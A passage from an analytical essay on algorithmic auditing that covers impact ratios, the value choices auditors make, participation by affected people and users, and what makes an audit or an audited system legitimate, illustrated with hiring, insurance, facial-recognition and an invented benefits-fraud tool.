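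The federal government is also abandoning the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The department says they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but National Law Review notes that the rule would not bind other agencies. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change the Act or stop private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. A ratio of 0.76 may soon carry less weight with federal officials than with a state court.

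An auditor also can't tell from a ratio why a gap exists. The Stanford researchers don't yet know why the pymetrics models produced one, according to Stanford University (2026). The same ratio could result if the models learned to prefer people who play games the way a client's current staff do, or if the applicants differed in ways that matter for the job.

A rejected applicant learns even less from the ratio. In the example with a ratio of 0.76, the employer selected 19 people from group B but would have selected 25 at group A's rate. Six people seem to be missing, but the ratio doesn't identify them among the 81 rejected applicants or show whether the employer made other mistakes that balanced out. Barach points out that a reviewer with a failing ratio and tens of thousands of decisions can't tell which ones to reopen.

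An impact ratio for one position also doesn't measure what happens to a person who applies for several. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently turned down the average 41.8% of its applicants. Such repeated rejection could occur even if every position had an impact ratio of 1.0, because the people rejected may come equally from every group. When Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 of its past applicants through 495 models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would have needed to try about 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

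## Which values an audit serves, and who chooses them

An auditor who reports only impact ratios has chosen to measure how groups fare rather than whether some people face rejection everywhere. She may have good reasons for that choice, but the data didn't determine it. Legislators, campaigners and companies expect audits to serve many values. The table applies eight of them to an invented example, a tool that a city uses to flag benefit claims for fraud investigation. The city freezes payments on a flagged claim while an investigator reviews it.

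| Value | What an auditor might ask about the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does it flag an honest claim or miss a fraudulent one? |
| Non-discrimination | Does it wrongly flag some groups more often than others? |
| Legality | Does the law let the city use these data for this purpose? |
| Privacy | Does it use more personal information than the job needs? |
| Due process | Do claimants get notice, reasons and a hearing before the money stops? |
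| Contestability | Can a claimant correct the data and get a wrong flag removed? |
| Public knowledge | Can residents find out that the tool exists and how well it works? |
| Social justice | Does it make life harder for people who are already poor, and should the city look for fraud this way at all? |

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues argue in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) that most audits concentrate on bias and neglect values that are hard to quantify, such as contestability. They arrange the values in a circle, placing those that share a motive next to each other and those that tend to conflict on opposite sides. An auditor could use the circle to anticipate a conflict, but would still need a way to decide which value should take priority. Yurrita and colleagues want people with different interests in the system to negotiate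 that.

### Collecting data to test for bias

To find out whether the benefits tool wrongly flags immigrants more often than other people, the auditor has to know which claimants are immigrants. The city may have good reasons not to record that. *Access Denied* (2025) points out that limited data makes differences between groups harder to estimate, especially when one group is much smaller than the other. A rule that protects everyone's privacy equally may therefore hide discrimination against minorities more than discrimination against larger groups.

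Privacy can also conflict with public knowledge, as it did for the reporters who kept Rotterdam's accidentally released welfare data until they had published.

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, describe the same conflict in their own work. They tested facial-analysis services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The pictures came from an existing collection in which about 82% showed White people and 7% Black people. To fill equal groups, the researchers had to use a much larger share of the pictures of Black celebrities.

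They estimate that a Black person's picture was twice as likely as a White person's to end up in the test. Their own counts, 29,613 pictures of Black people and 338,896 of White people, suggest it was about 11 times as likely. Either way, the people the audit was meant to protect gave up more privacy for it.

The celebrities in the facial-recognition test had not agreed to be included, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them. Celebrities can probably tolerate the extra exposure, but companies that want more varied faces also use pictures of ordinary people. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs whose owners had licensed them for public use but had not agreed to their inclusion in the dataset. One startup made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect images of millions of citizens' faces.

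### Exposing harm without adding to it

Publishing a test's data lets other people check the test, but it exposes the people in the data. A company can also train its product on the published pictures and pass the test without fixing the underlying fault. Naming the company pressures it to improve, but may also make its product harder to test. After auditors named them, IBM removed facial recognition from its public interface and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. Raji and colleagues note that business customers may still use products that outsiders can no longer easily examine.

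Some tests could harm people who have no part in the dispute. A live tester who goes to a job interview may take the place of a genuine candidate, which is one reason researchers often stop at the callback. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) discusses ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that alerts police to sounds like gunfire. To test it from outside, an auditor would have to fire a gun or play a recording of one and see whether armed police arrived, which nobody should do in a neighbourhood where people live.

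An audit can also help improve a product that some people would rather see abolished. In the celebrity test, Clarifai's gender classifier was 19.1 percentage points more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. For Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier auditors had publicly criticised over the same task, the largest gap between groups was half a point or less. But both companies' software had gaps of about 29 points when estimating age, so they may have fixed only what auditors had tested.

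Narrowing the accuracy gaps in gender classification does little for transgender people, because the software can harm them even when it assigns the label its makers consider correct. Geiger and colleagues cite critics of police surveillance, who object that police would still use more accurate facial recognition mostly in minority neighbourhoods.

Raji and colleagues conclude that a bad test result can justify halting a product, but a good one isn't enough to justify using it. This seems right for facial recognition, where the test leaves out most of what people object to. A city that must decide whether to use a benefits tool will need evidence beyond the test before approving it.

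### Does an audit only measure?

An auditor might reply that these are problems for politicians, and that her job is only to measure. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An auditor compares a system's behaviour with a standard.
2. Whether the system meets the standard is a matter of fact, which doesn't depend on the auditor's politics.
3. Other people choose the standard and decide what to do about the result.
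4. So an auditor who does her job properly makes no value judgements of her own.

The second premise is mostly sound. If a tool selected 19 of 100 applicants from a group, that is true whoever counts them. The third premise is often false, because the auditor has to either answer several questions that nobody else has settled or let the auditee answer them.

One choice in an audit is what to examine. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, to audit one of its tools, and the firm found no bias. According to Geiger and colleagues, HireVue did not allow the audit to cover its most controversial features, including facial analysis and predictions of job performance. Vecchione and colleagues add that the report gave no details of the data behind the finding.

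The choice of groups matters just as much. The outside researchers whom pymetrics paid to audit its hiring games did not test combinations of race and sex. When Bommasani and colleagues later did so, they found more adverse impact against Black women than tests by race or sex alone had shown. Even a single category, such as race, needs a definition. An auditor could use the race people report, the race someone else assigns them from a photograph, or their skin tone, and each might give a different result.

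The auditor also has to choose a metric, and COMPAS looked fair by one measure of error and unfair by another.

Finally, the auditor has to choose thresholds. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's facial-recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, although Amazon recommended 99% for public safety uses. The ACLU answered that 80% was the default setting. The ACLU's choice seems reasonable, since Vecchione and colleagues cite research showing that police often depart from good practice with this technology. But it rests on a judgement that likely use matters more than recommended use.

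An auditor makes a similar judgement when she decides how much evidence to demand. If she reports a gap only when she is almost certain of it, she will accuse fewer innocent companies but miss more real discrimination than if she accepted weaker evidence. She can't decide which mistake is worse without considering what each would do to people.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) concludes more broadly that benchmarks and methods reproduce the auditor's worldview. That worldview does shape the question an auditor asks, but it has less influence on the answer, because someone who disagrees with the ACLU can run the same photographs at a 99% confidence threshold and publish the result.

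### When the law makes the choices

A defender of neutrality could say that this shows only that the rules have gaps. If a law or public standard specifies the target, groups, metric and threshold, the auditor's own values matter much less.

Colorado has come close to doing this. In 2021 the state passed a law against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the draft rules for testing life insurance. The article is by ORCAA, which helped the state's insurance regulator implement the law. An insurer had to use a regression to compare denials and prices across races. It could control for the type of policy, the size of the death benefit, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. If a difference was substantial and statistically significant, the insurer had to investigate further and might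 have to correct it. Under such rules, two competent auditors with opposite politics should get much the same result from the same records.

The value judgements remain, but a public body has made them openly. The law covers religion, disability, sexual orientation and other characteristics, but the regulator chose to start with race and ethnicity. It also decided which differences between applicants could legitimately explain a difference in price.

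The choice of which factors to control for can determine an audit's whole result. American mortgage lenders rely on FICO scores, which rate how likely people are to repay a debt and are lower on average for Black and Hispanic applicants. A lender would call the score a legitimate factor, but it favours homeowners, because mortgage payments have long counted towards it, while rent began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. Decades of racist lending policy helped determine who owns a home. The ORCAA article leaves open whether an auditor should control for the score and calls this a question of ethics and policy, "not a math problem".

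In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) gives a hypothetical example of a clear finding: a student lender's interest rates are "fair" in the sense that average rates differ by less than one percentage point across races, after accounting for FICO scores. The finding is precise, but anyone who accepts it as showing fairness must also accept credit scores as a legitimate basis for charging different rates.

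An auditor can also choose which law to follow. The pymetrics researchers justified leaving out combined groups partly by saying that the relevant regulators did not recognise them. Geiger and colleagues reply that New York City, San Francisco and Canada, among others, explicitly prohibit discrimination against such groups, and that even under the federal guidance, the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could be a sign of discrimination.

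Geiger and colleagues think an audit can settle a question of fact only where everyone involved strongly agrees on the standards, the categories and the use of the system. This condition seems too strict, because an auditor can establish that an insurer broke Colorado's rule even if every insurer in the state opposes the rule. But an audit can't show that the rule is good, so people who think it omits the harm that matters most to them have no reason to drop their objections when a company passes the audit.

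### Asking the people affected

The people a system affects may know about harms that neither the law nor the experts have considered. Early discrimination testers took this seriously in the community self-surveys of the 1940s and 1950s, where local people organised the study and collected the data, and researchers trained and supported them. A 1951 manual said that "knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge", and that people who had done the research themselves would be more willing to act on it.

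Vecchione and colleagues describe how researchers drifted away from auditing in partnership with communities. These partnerships took a lot of time and money, and universities gave academics little reason to pursue them. Social scientists also came to expect more sophisticated statistics, and employers and landlords moved their application forms online. Fictitious résumés suited these conditions better than live testers did.

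The change had drawbacks. When researchers send each employer only one application, they can estimate how much discrimination there is in a city but can't identify which employers discriminate. Two historians of the method, quoted by Vecchione and colleagues, call this "villainy without villains". Invented applicants also can't describe how it felt to be turned down for a flat, and such stories had helped to persuade the public. Researchers also learned less about the later stages of hiring. In one review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer.

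Algorithmic auditors usually test a named system, so they can avoid the first of these problems, but they may still choose their questions without asking anyone affected. Binns and colleagues' study with Uber drivers shows that community involvement doesn't have to mean small samples. But researchers also gained precision when they gave up live testers. Bertrand and Mullainathan would have struggled to get results as precise as theirs by sending volunteers to interviews.

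O'Neil's *ethical matrix* is a way to bring affected people into a commercial audit. The auditor first specifies who uses the system, on whom, and for what decision. She then asks each group with a stake in the system how it could fail or succeed for them. The groups become the rows of a table and their concerns the columns. She colours a cell red if the group could suffer grave harm or the system would break a firm rule such as a law, yellow if there is some cause for worry, and green if there is none. To judge severity, she considers how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly.

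For the invented benefits tool, a small matrix might look like this:

| | Honest claim flagged | Fraud missed | Reason for a flag kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | Red: the rent goes unpaid | Green | Red: they can't correct a mistake |
| Honest claimants who struggle with the language | Red: they may also miss the deadline to reply | Green | Red: they need help even to ask |
| Caseworkers | Yellow: more calls and appeals | Green | Yellow: they can't explain the decision |
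| The city | Yellow: back payments and complaints | Yellow: it loses money | Red: the law requires reasons |

The auditor then turns the red cells into things she can check. Suppose the tool screens 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. It flags 500, and 120 of those are fraudulent, so the city freezes payments on 380 of the 9,800 honest claims, or 3.9%. Among the 980 honest claimants who struggle with the language, the tool flags 98, or 10%. Among the other 8,820, it flags 282, or 3.2%. The auditor would have missed this difference if she had looked only at the overall rate, and she might not have made language a separate row if nobody had mentioned the deadlines.

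Suppose that with a higher cut-off the tool would flag 220 claims, 80 of them fraudulent. The city would freeze 240 fewer honest claims and miss 40 more fraudulent ones. The matrix shows that one kind of error harms claimants and the other harms the city. But someone has to decide whether sparing six honest households is worth missing one fraud, and people in different rows of the matrix will probably disagree. ORCAA's slides for the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025) treat deciding how big a difference counts as "big" as a separate process.

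The auditor also keeps considerable control, because she decides whom to invite, who can speak for a group and how to colour the cells. The ORCAA article concedes that she can't find a representative for every view, and recommends revising the matrix as new concerns appear. Its examples don't show much power passing to affected people. In the Colorado example, the law had already defined the groups and concerns. The article also claims that such an audit could have prevented the failure of Tessa, a chatbot that gave diet advice to people with eating disorders, but ORCAA drew up its matrix for Tessa after the failure.

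*Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well lay people do this kind of work. The researchers recruited 110 people online to assess government systems, such as one that allocates public housing, and each person judged up to three of 13 scenarios. In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they named only about half of the groups on the researchers' list. They usually recognised risks to racial and ethnic groups, but when the researchers considered parents at risk, participants named them only 29% of the time. Parents were over-represented among the people Rotterdam's model scored highest, so a panel like this might have missed a real problem there.

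The researchers wrote the list of correct answers, so the score measures how much participants agreed with experts, not whether either side was right. The participants had also seen sample answers from a fictional social worker, which may have steered them towards concerns about equality. They were paid online volunteers with no personal stake in the systems, so the study can't show what people who depend on housing or benefits would have said.

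Almost three-quarters of the participants rejected the idea that AI should use only objective data to ensure fairness. But about half agreed that an algorithm should stick to its main goal and leave human needs and well-being aside.

### Users who find the problem themselves

Users can notice that something is wrong without being invited to look. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which people found apparent faults in systems they were using, and studied four in depth. The process usually begins when someone notices a problem and tells other people. They suggest and test explanations, and sometimes the company makes a change.

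In one case, Zoom's software removed a Black man's head during a video call, and his White colleague posted a picture of the two of them on Twitter. Twitter's preview cropped the picture to show only the White man. Other users posted their own pictures, compared results and argued over explanations. Twitter had already tested the cropping software for bias, but its engineers had not foreseen how people would use it. In another case, small business owners on the review site Yelp investigated together whether the site treated them worse if they didn't buy advertising.

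Users have different backgrounds from professionals and use products in ways the makers never considered, so they can find faults that professionals overlook. One development team spent months looking for race and gender bias in its image-captioning software. The team learned only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. In a more organised trial, lay people used a tool called IndieLabel to examine Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford HAI, they found some problems that experts already knew about and others that nobody had reported.

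Users can also report a problem that officials don't confirm. In 2019 an entrepreneur complained that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and many other customers reported similar differences. New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple of wrongdoing. Shen and colleagues can't say how often users' complaints go unconfirmed, because they began with famous cases and searched the news and social media for more, which would seldom have turned up complaints that had no effect. Several of their "everyday users" were also professional researchers, including Joy Buolamwini, who began the *Gender Shades* project after facial-analysis software failed to detect her face.

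What users find depends partly on who they are. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, found that people's own experience of bias guided where they looked. It also depends on the tools they have. Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 60 people without special expertise to look for gender bias in software that writes captions for pictures. Each participant used one of three interfaces:

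- a basic one for examining pictures and captions
- the basic one plus a masking tool, for hiding part of a picture
- the basic one plus a filtering tool, for finding captions that contained a particular word

People with the masking tool could test which details of a picture, such as an object or the background, affected its caption. People with the filtering tool noticed broader differences in how the software described men and women. So non-experts can produce useful evidence, but whoever designs the interface influences which biases they find. The researchers also chose all 80 pictures to bring out gender bias in occupations. As Mohammadzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, this left little chance of finding bias by race, age or disability, and they did not specifically recruit people from marginalised groups.

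Lawmakers, affected groups and users seem suited to different choices. A company needs to know in advance which groups it must compare and what gap is too large, so a law should set at least minimum requirements for both. People affected by a system are better placed to say which harms an auditor should look for. Users can report faults that nobody expected, and an auditor can then test for them on a proper sample, as Vecchione and colleagues suggest. User reports work badly for systems like the benefits tool, though, because claimants can't see one another's results and may not know that the tool exists.

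### The power test

All of these people may come too late to question what the system is for. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, an auditor checks the system against that target, and the choice returns to the public with an auditor's approval. To prevent this, they want audits of important systems to include a *power test* with four questions:

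1. Who defined the problem, and what would happen without automation?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and could the institution switch suppliers or shut the system down?
3. Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors and extra work?
4. Who can contest a decision, and can they reach a person with the power to correct it?

To answer the third question for the benefits tool, the auditor would have to count the hours that honest claimants spend proving their innocence against the system, even if the city saves money. To answer the fourth, she would have to check that appeals work in practice, not just that the city sends a letter explaining them. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the test to existing assessments and purchasing rules, without creating a new regulator. They also want affected communities to have a say in the objective before launch. The EU's rules for assessing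 a system's effects on fundamental rights encourage such participation only "where appropriate".

They expect the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. They agree that auditors shouldn't replace legislators or courts, but argue that the objective is already a policy choice and that treating it as a technical detail protects it from scrutiny. This answers the objection for the first two questions, since an auditor can record who chose an objective or owns a model without approving or condemning it. It is less convincing for the third, because somebody has to decide which burdens to count and how to weigh a claimant's lost afternoon against the city's savings, and the proposal sets no threshold for failing a system.

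Even so, an auditor who asked the first question might discover that the city's finance department chose to predict fraud without considering any alternative. The same records might have helped the city find people entitled to more money than they were getting.

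## What makes an audit legitimate

A city may have had the right to use software to predict fraud even if doing so was unwise. That right is separate from a particular auditor's right to judge the software, though people often merge the two when they call an audited system "legitimate". A regulator with full legal powers might audit software that the city had no authority to use, and a charlatan might audit software that the city used lawfully.

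### Acceptance and rightful authority

"Legitimate" has two senses, and a survey can measure only the first, in which an organisation is legitimate if people accept it. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) reviews research on how organisations win this acceptance and identifies three main forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest and moral legitimacy on its approval, while cognitive legitimacy exists when the audience finds the organisation easy to understand or takes it for granted. A hiring score could have all three. Recruiters may like it because it saves time, managers may think it fairer than a hunch, and after a few years everyone may take it for granted. Management scholars still study legitimacy largely as perception, as *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler and colleagues, 2026) describes.

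In the second sense, legitimacy is the rightful authority to decide or to judge. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask what justifies some people holding power over others in a society of free and equal people. Someone who says that police have no business using facial recognition is making a claim about rightful authority, not about public opinion. The public can also be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out.

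Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated decisions, because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day, software looks objective, and companies keep its workings secret. An audit could add to the problem by making people more comfortable with a system, whatever the auditor checked. But public acceptance still matters in practice, because organisations need it to keep operating. Campaigners can therefore force changes by threatening it, as they did over sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

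### Deciding well and having the right to decide

Other writers avoid that confusion but, according to Stone and Mittelstadt, mistake good performance for authority. Some call automated systems illegitimate for being inaccurate, inefficient or unfair. Others say that officials who don't understand the software they use lose their right to decide, because legislators gave them power for their expertise.

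Stone and Mittelstadt, borrowing from the philosopher Seth Lazar, divide questions about power into *who* may use it, *how* they should use it and for *what* ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone decides, and expertise helps people decide well and pursue the right goals, but none of these establishes who has the right to decide.

Making good decisions is not enough to give someone authority over other people. The main example is a friend who is bad with money. You care about her and would manage her savings better than she does, but you still have no right to manage them. If good decisions were enough, a company could gain authority over people just by improving its software.

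Some philosophers disagree, holding that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. The savings example doesn't fully refute this view, because your friend can manage her own money but can't approve her own benefit claim. Somebody else has to decide it, and competence surely affects who that should be. But a software vendor that judged claims better than the city's caseworkers still couldn't start refusing claims on its own initiative. So competence seems relevant to authority but not sufficient for it.

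An institution can also lose authority by using its power badly. If a legislature lets a city stop benefits only after a fair hearing, the city exceeds its powers when it stops them without one. A good purpose can sometimes justify using power that nobody should have had. The apartheid government in South Africa had no right to rule, but it was better for it to enforce the law against murder than not to.

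Many automated systems rely on authority that already exists. An employer may choose among applicants within the law, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that it needs no new permission to do so. They think that whether existing authority is enough becomes an open question again when software brings new people into the decision or substantially changes the power involved. COMPAS, for example, gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. It is hard to say what counts as a substantial change. A court doesn't need new authority to buy filing cabinets and probably does need it to use a score that helps decide who goes to jail, but much software falls between these cases.

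Where new authority is needed, they consider three possible sources:

- **Consent** works only if people know about the system and could reasonably refuse it. An applicant who doesn't know that software scored her can't have agreed to it, and a defendant can't pick a court that doesn't use risk scores. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt think that consent can at best justify low-stakes uses.
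- **Public reason**, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires a justification that no reasonable person would reject. This may settle questions about basic rights, but reasonable people will disagree about how many honest claimants a city may investigate to catch one fraud.
- **Democratic authorisation** gives citizens equal influence over the rules. They needn't vote on technical details. A parliament already allows insurers to set premiums, subject to rules on capital and discrimination, without deciding what anybody pays.

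They are most hopeful about the third. Since no real democracy gives everyone equal influence, they treat the resulting legitimacy as a matter of degree, but they don't say how unequal a process can be before it confers no legitimacy.

### Where an auditor's authority might come from

Auditors also exercise power, some much more than others. Someone who tests a public website and publishes her opinion needs no more authority than any other critic, but someone who can force a company to open its files, or who issues a certificate the company needs before it can sell its product, needs much more. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors often encounter differing views of what makes an auditor legitimate. Some of that disagreement may arise because people expect critics and certifiers to have the same credentials.

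**Legal mandate.** *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) calls authorisation the most important difference between auditors. A regulator can examine a company's software in ways that would expose an unauthorised auditor to legal trouble, and a contract can give a hired auditor similar permission. Rivals of American Airlines had data showing that the airline's reservation system was biased, but only the Civil Aeronautics Board could ban the bias.

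A legal mandate doesn't make an auditor's findings any sounder. The EU's Digital Services Act gives official status to vetted researchers and to "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle first. Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, created no equivalent of the vetted researcher, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. A researcher could therefore run the same test on the same platform and have official standing under one law but not the other.

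Expertise and sound method, such as assigning names at random and collecting enough applications, give people a reason to believe an audit's results. But they aren't enough to make the audit legitimate, since an expert who broke into a vendor's servers might produce an excellent audit with no right to access them. It is also hard to tell who the experts are. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* observes that most proposed policies contain little about auditors' qualifications or quality control, and that there is no consensus on how to perform an audit.

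Independence matters because most readers can't repeat an audit and have to trust the auditor, which they have less reason to do if the auditor profits from a pass. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) treats independence as part of the promise of ethics audits because it contributes to objectivity. But an independent auditor can still use an unsound method, and an interested party can sometimes be believed. When the maker of the hospital software confirmed the racial bias, its confirmation was more convincing because it had an interest in the opposite result. Similarly, AstraZeneca both funded Mökander's doctorate and was the subject of its case study, but he disclosed this and concluded that such audits have significant limitations.

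A fair procedure helps make an audit legitimate. An auditee that can respond to the findings may catch mistakes, and people who say the system harmed them should also be heard. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposes a procedure for public agencies that includes both ideas, with public notice, a comment period and a period in which people can challenge the agency. The proposal is for impact assessments, but an audit could follow similar steps.

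An auditor testing a landlord for discrimination should ask for his side after the test, since advance warning would spoil it, and before she publishes. A fair hearing does not require letting him block publication. Even a fair procedure can produce a worthless audit if the standard it applies requires nothing important.

People affected by a system's decisions have a claim to help decide how it is judged. According to a summary by IFOW, a British research institute, the framework of Reisman and colleagues would have affected communities help determine "where – or if" a system's use is acceptable. The "if" matters because an auditor who only asks people how to improve a system has already assumed that it should exist.

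Participation can still mislead an auditor when few of the participants are affected by the system. Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents about its benefits tool and 900 approve. If only 40 of the 1,000 receive benefits, all 40 could be among the 100 who object. The auditor could then report 90% support for a system that every benefit recipient in the sample opposed.

Readers don't have to trust an auditor as much if she publishes her methods and results, because other people can check them for errors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that the prospect of outside checks can also make auditors more rigorous. It recommends a registry of audit results, so that companies can't hide findings behind confidentiality agreements. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) found no such registry in its survey of auditing tools. It adds that published reports let journalists and policymakers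 hold an organisation to account without running their own tests.

Publishing an audit report doesn't necessarily allow people to check its findings. Readers of the HireVue report knew what the auditor had concluded but had no way to challenge it, because they lacked details of the data.

An audit can draw authority from a mandate, good methods and publication, but these aren't interchangeable. A mandate can oblige a company to cooperate, which better statistics can't do. Good methods and publication give people reasons to believe the result, so an auditor with a mandate still has to get the statistics right.

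### Three hard cases

Suppose a law requires an auditor to confirm that every vendor of hiring software has a written fairness policy, and nothing else. (New York's bias audit, which requires impact ratios but sets no minimum for them, is a milder example.) An auditor who reads the policy and signs the form has legitimately done what the law asks, but her authority covers only the existence of the policy. If the vendor then advertises its software as "independently audited for fairness", it is claiming her approval for software she never examined.

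No law had appointed the reporters who investigated Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, and they depended on what the city released, deliberately or by accident. But people had good reason to believe them, because they had the model itself, they explained their methods in public, and the city confirmed one of their most damaging findings, that nobody had run its script for detecting bias. Their legitimacy was weakest when it came to keeping the training data, which the city had released by accident, because the rigour of their analysis doesn't show that they had a right to keep it.

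The reporters also couldn't order the city to do anything. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) points out that even the audits that made headlines have depended on companies choosing to act. A court might be able to compel a change, but *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* explains that courts generally hear only people with a stake in the outcome. A reporter might therefore be unable to sue, but a claimant whom the model had flagged could sue and use the reporter's findings as evidence.

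In the third case, a ministry uses software to decide which citizens may leave the country, although the constitution gives it no power to restrict travel. A government auditor with full access finds that the software applies the ministry's criteria with very few errors, at the same rate for every group. Everyone it refuses is given reasons and can appeal. The auditor is independent, consults travellers, hears the ministry's side and publishes everything.

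The auditor has all six kinds of authority, but the ministry still has no right to stop anyone at the border, so the software's accuracy only makes the abuse more thorough. She would have found this problem if her standard had included the system's legal basis, but that check would not always be enough. Apartheid South Africa passed statutes to support its policies, so an auditor who looked only for a valid statute would have found one.

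### From "it passed" to "it is legitimate"

ICLR Blogposts describes fairness audits as "legitimation theater", because a company can use a pass to defend itself in court, reassure its staff and discourage further questions. The reasoning that makes this possible goes roughly as follows:

1. The auditor had the authority and the skill to judge the system.
2. She found that the system met the standard.
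3. A system that meets the standard decides accurately and fairly.
4. An organisation that decides accurately and fairly has the right to decide.
5. So the system's decisions are legitimate.

The first premise may well be true. The second depends on the evidence, and it can stop being true when the company updates its software. The third is usually false, because no standard covers everything that matters. The hospital software could pass an accuracy test while understating how ill Black patients were.

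The fourth premise is false even when the other three are true, as the travel case shows. A better audit can't make it true, because the premise concerns the ministry's right to decide, not the quality of its decisions.

A more modest version of the argument works. Its fourth premise is instead that a body with the right to grant the power has granted it to the organisation, on condition that the system meets the standard. Colorado's rules for life insurers are close to this. Passing the required test is evidence that an insurer has stayed within one of the limits on its power to set prices. But the power comes from the legislature, and the auditor only checks whether the insurer has kept to the terms.

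On this version, people learn more from a failed audit than from a passed one. One serious breach can show that an insurer has exceeded its authority, but an insurer that passes may not have met all the other conditions. An organisation with the right to decide can still decide wrongly, just as a court with the authority to try a defendant may convict an innocent one. People with legitimate power over others therefore still need to offer an appeal.

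An auditor could also examine authority directly. Stone and Mittelstadt suggest working out what makes automated power legitimate, independently of public opinion, and then auditing decision-makers against those criteria. For the benefits tool, an auditor might ask which law allows the city to freeze payments, whether elected councillors approved the tool, and how much of the policy the vendor decided. She could report that an approval is missing but would have no power to grant it.

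### Ritual and record

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubted that audits deliver what people expect of them long before anyone audited hiring software. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes an "audit explosion" in other fields and calls audits "rituals of verification". Power argued that the demand for audits had outgrown what auditors could do, and that organisations were making their work more formal so that someone could audit it. He also argued that audits impose their own values and can leave the audited organisation working worse than before.

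Power's account of auditing as a ritual helps explain how an audit could win acceptance for a system without giving anyone a reason to trust it, since a ritual can reassure people even if nobody learns anything from it. A vendor of hiring software, for example, might come to choose features that are easy to document over ones that help recruiters judge applicants. This would make the yearly audit report look better but might leave applicants worse off.

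In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021) partly answers the worry about empty compliance. He expects companies to turn vague legal duties into checklists, ethics officers and boards that may change very little. But he separates two purposes of an assessment. One is to make developers think about harm early, which a company can easily frustrate. The other is to leave documents that regulators and the public can learn from, which can happen even if some companies don't comply fully.

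He gives the example of a company that finds customers for car dealers. It wanted to keep more of its dealers, so it tried to send them better leads. The task became matching customers with dealers, then estimating customers' credit scores, and finally, because the data were poor, predicting whether a score was above or below 500. Each step had a practical reason. Someone who saw only the finished model would not know that it began as a way to retain dealers, but a record of the steps would let an outsider ask whether credit was sensible to predict.

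Selbst's reply concerns impact assessments, but it also applies to audits. Even an auditor who asks only formal questions may make a company write down who approved a system, what it was for and which tests the company ran. A journalist or a claimant's lawyer could later make better use of those answers. Selbst admits that his optimism may be unwarranted, and he wants the law to set clear minimum standards because companies can most easily reduce a duty to a formality when its wording is vague.

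Record-keeping also changes the work that people record. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and found tensions between what their organisations wanted from records and what outsiders required, as well as resistance to record-keeping from some employees. If staff arrange their work to look good in the log, the log becomes less useful to the next auditor. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics of his book with a model of how audit trails form and shape organisations from within.

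Rotterdam provides some support for both Power and Selbst. The city's bias check existed only as a file, which made it a formal safeguard with almost no substance. But because the file survived and the city released it, reporters could ask whether anyone had used it. By contrast, EPIC couldn't get the validation results for Fraudcaster, so if they exist, they have so far helped no outsiders.

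## Auditor independence: who pays, who has access and who checks the auditor

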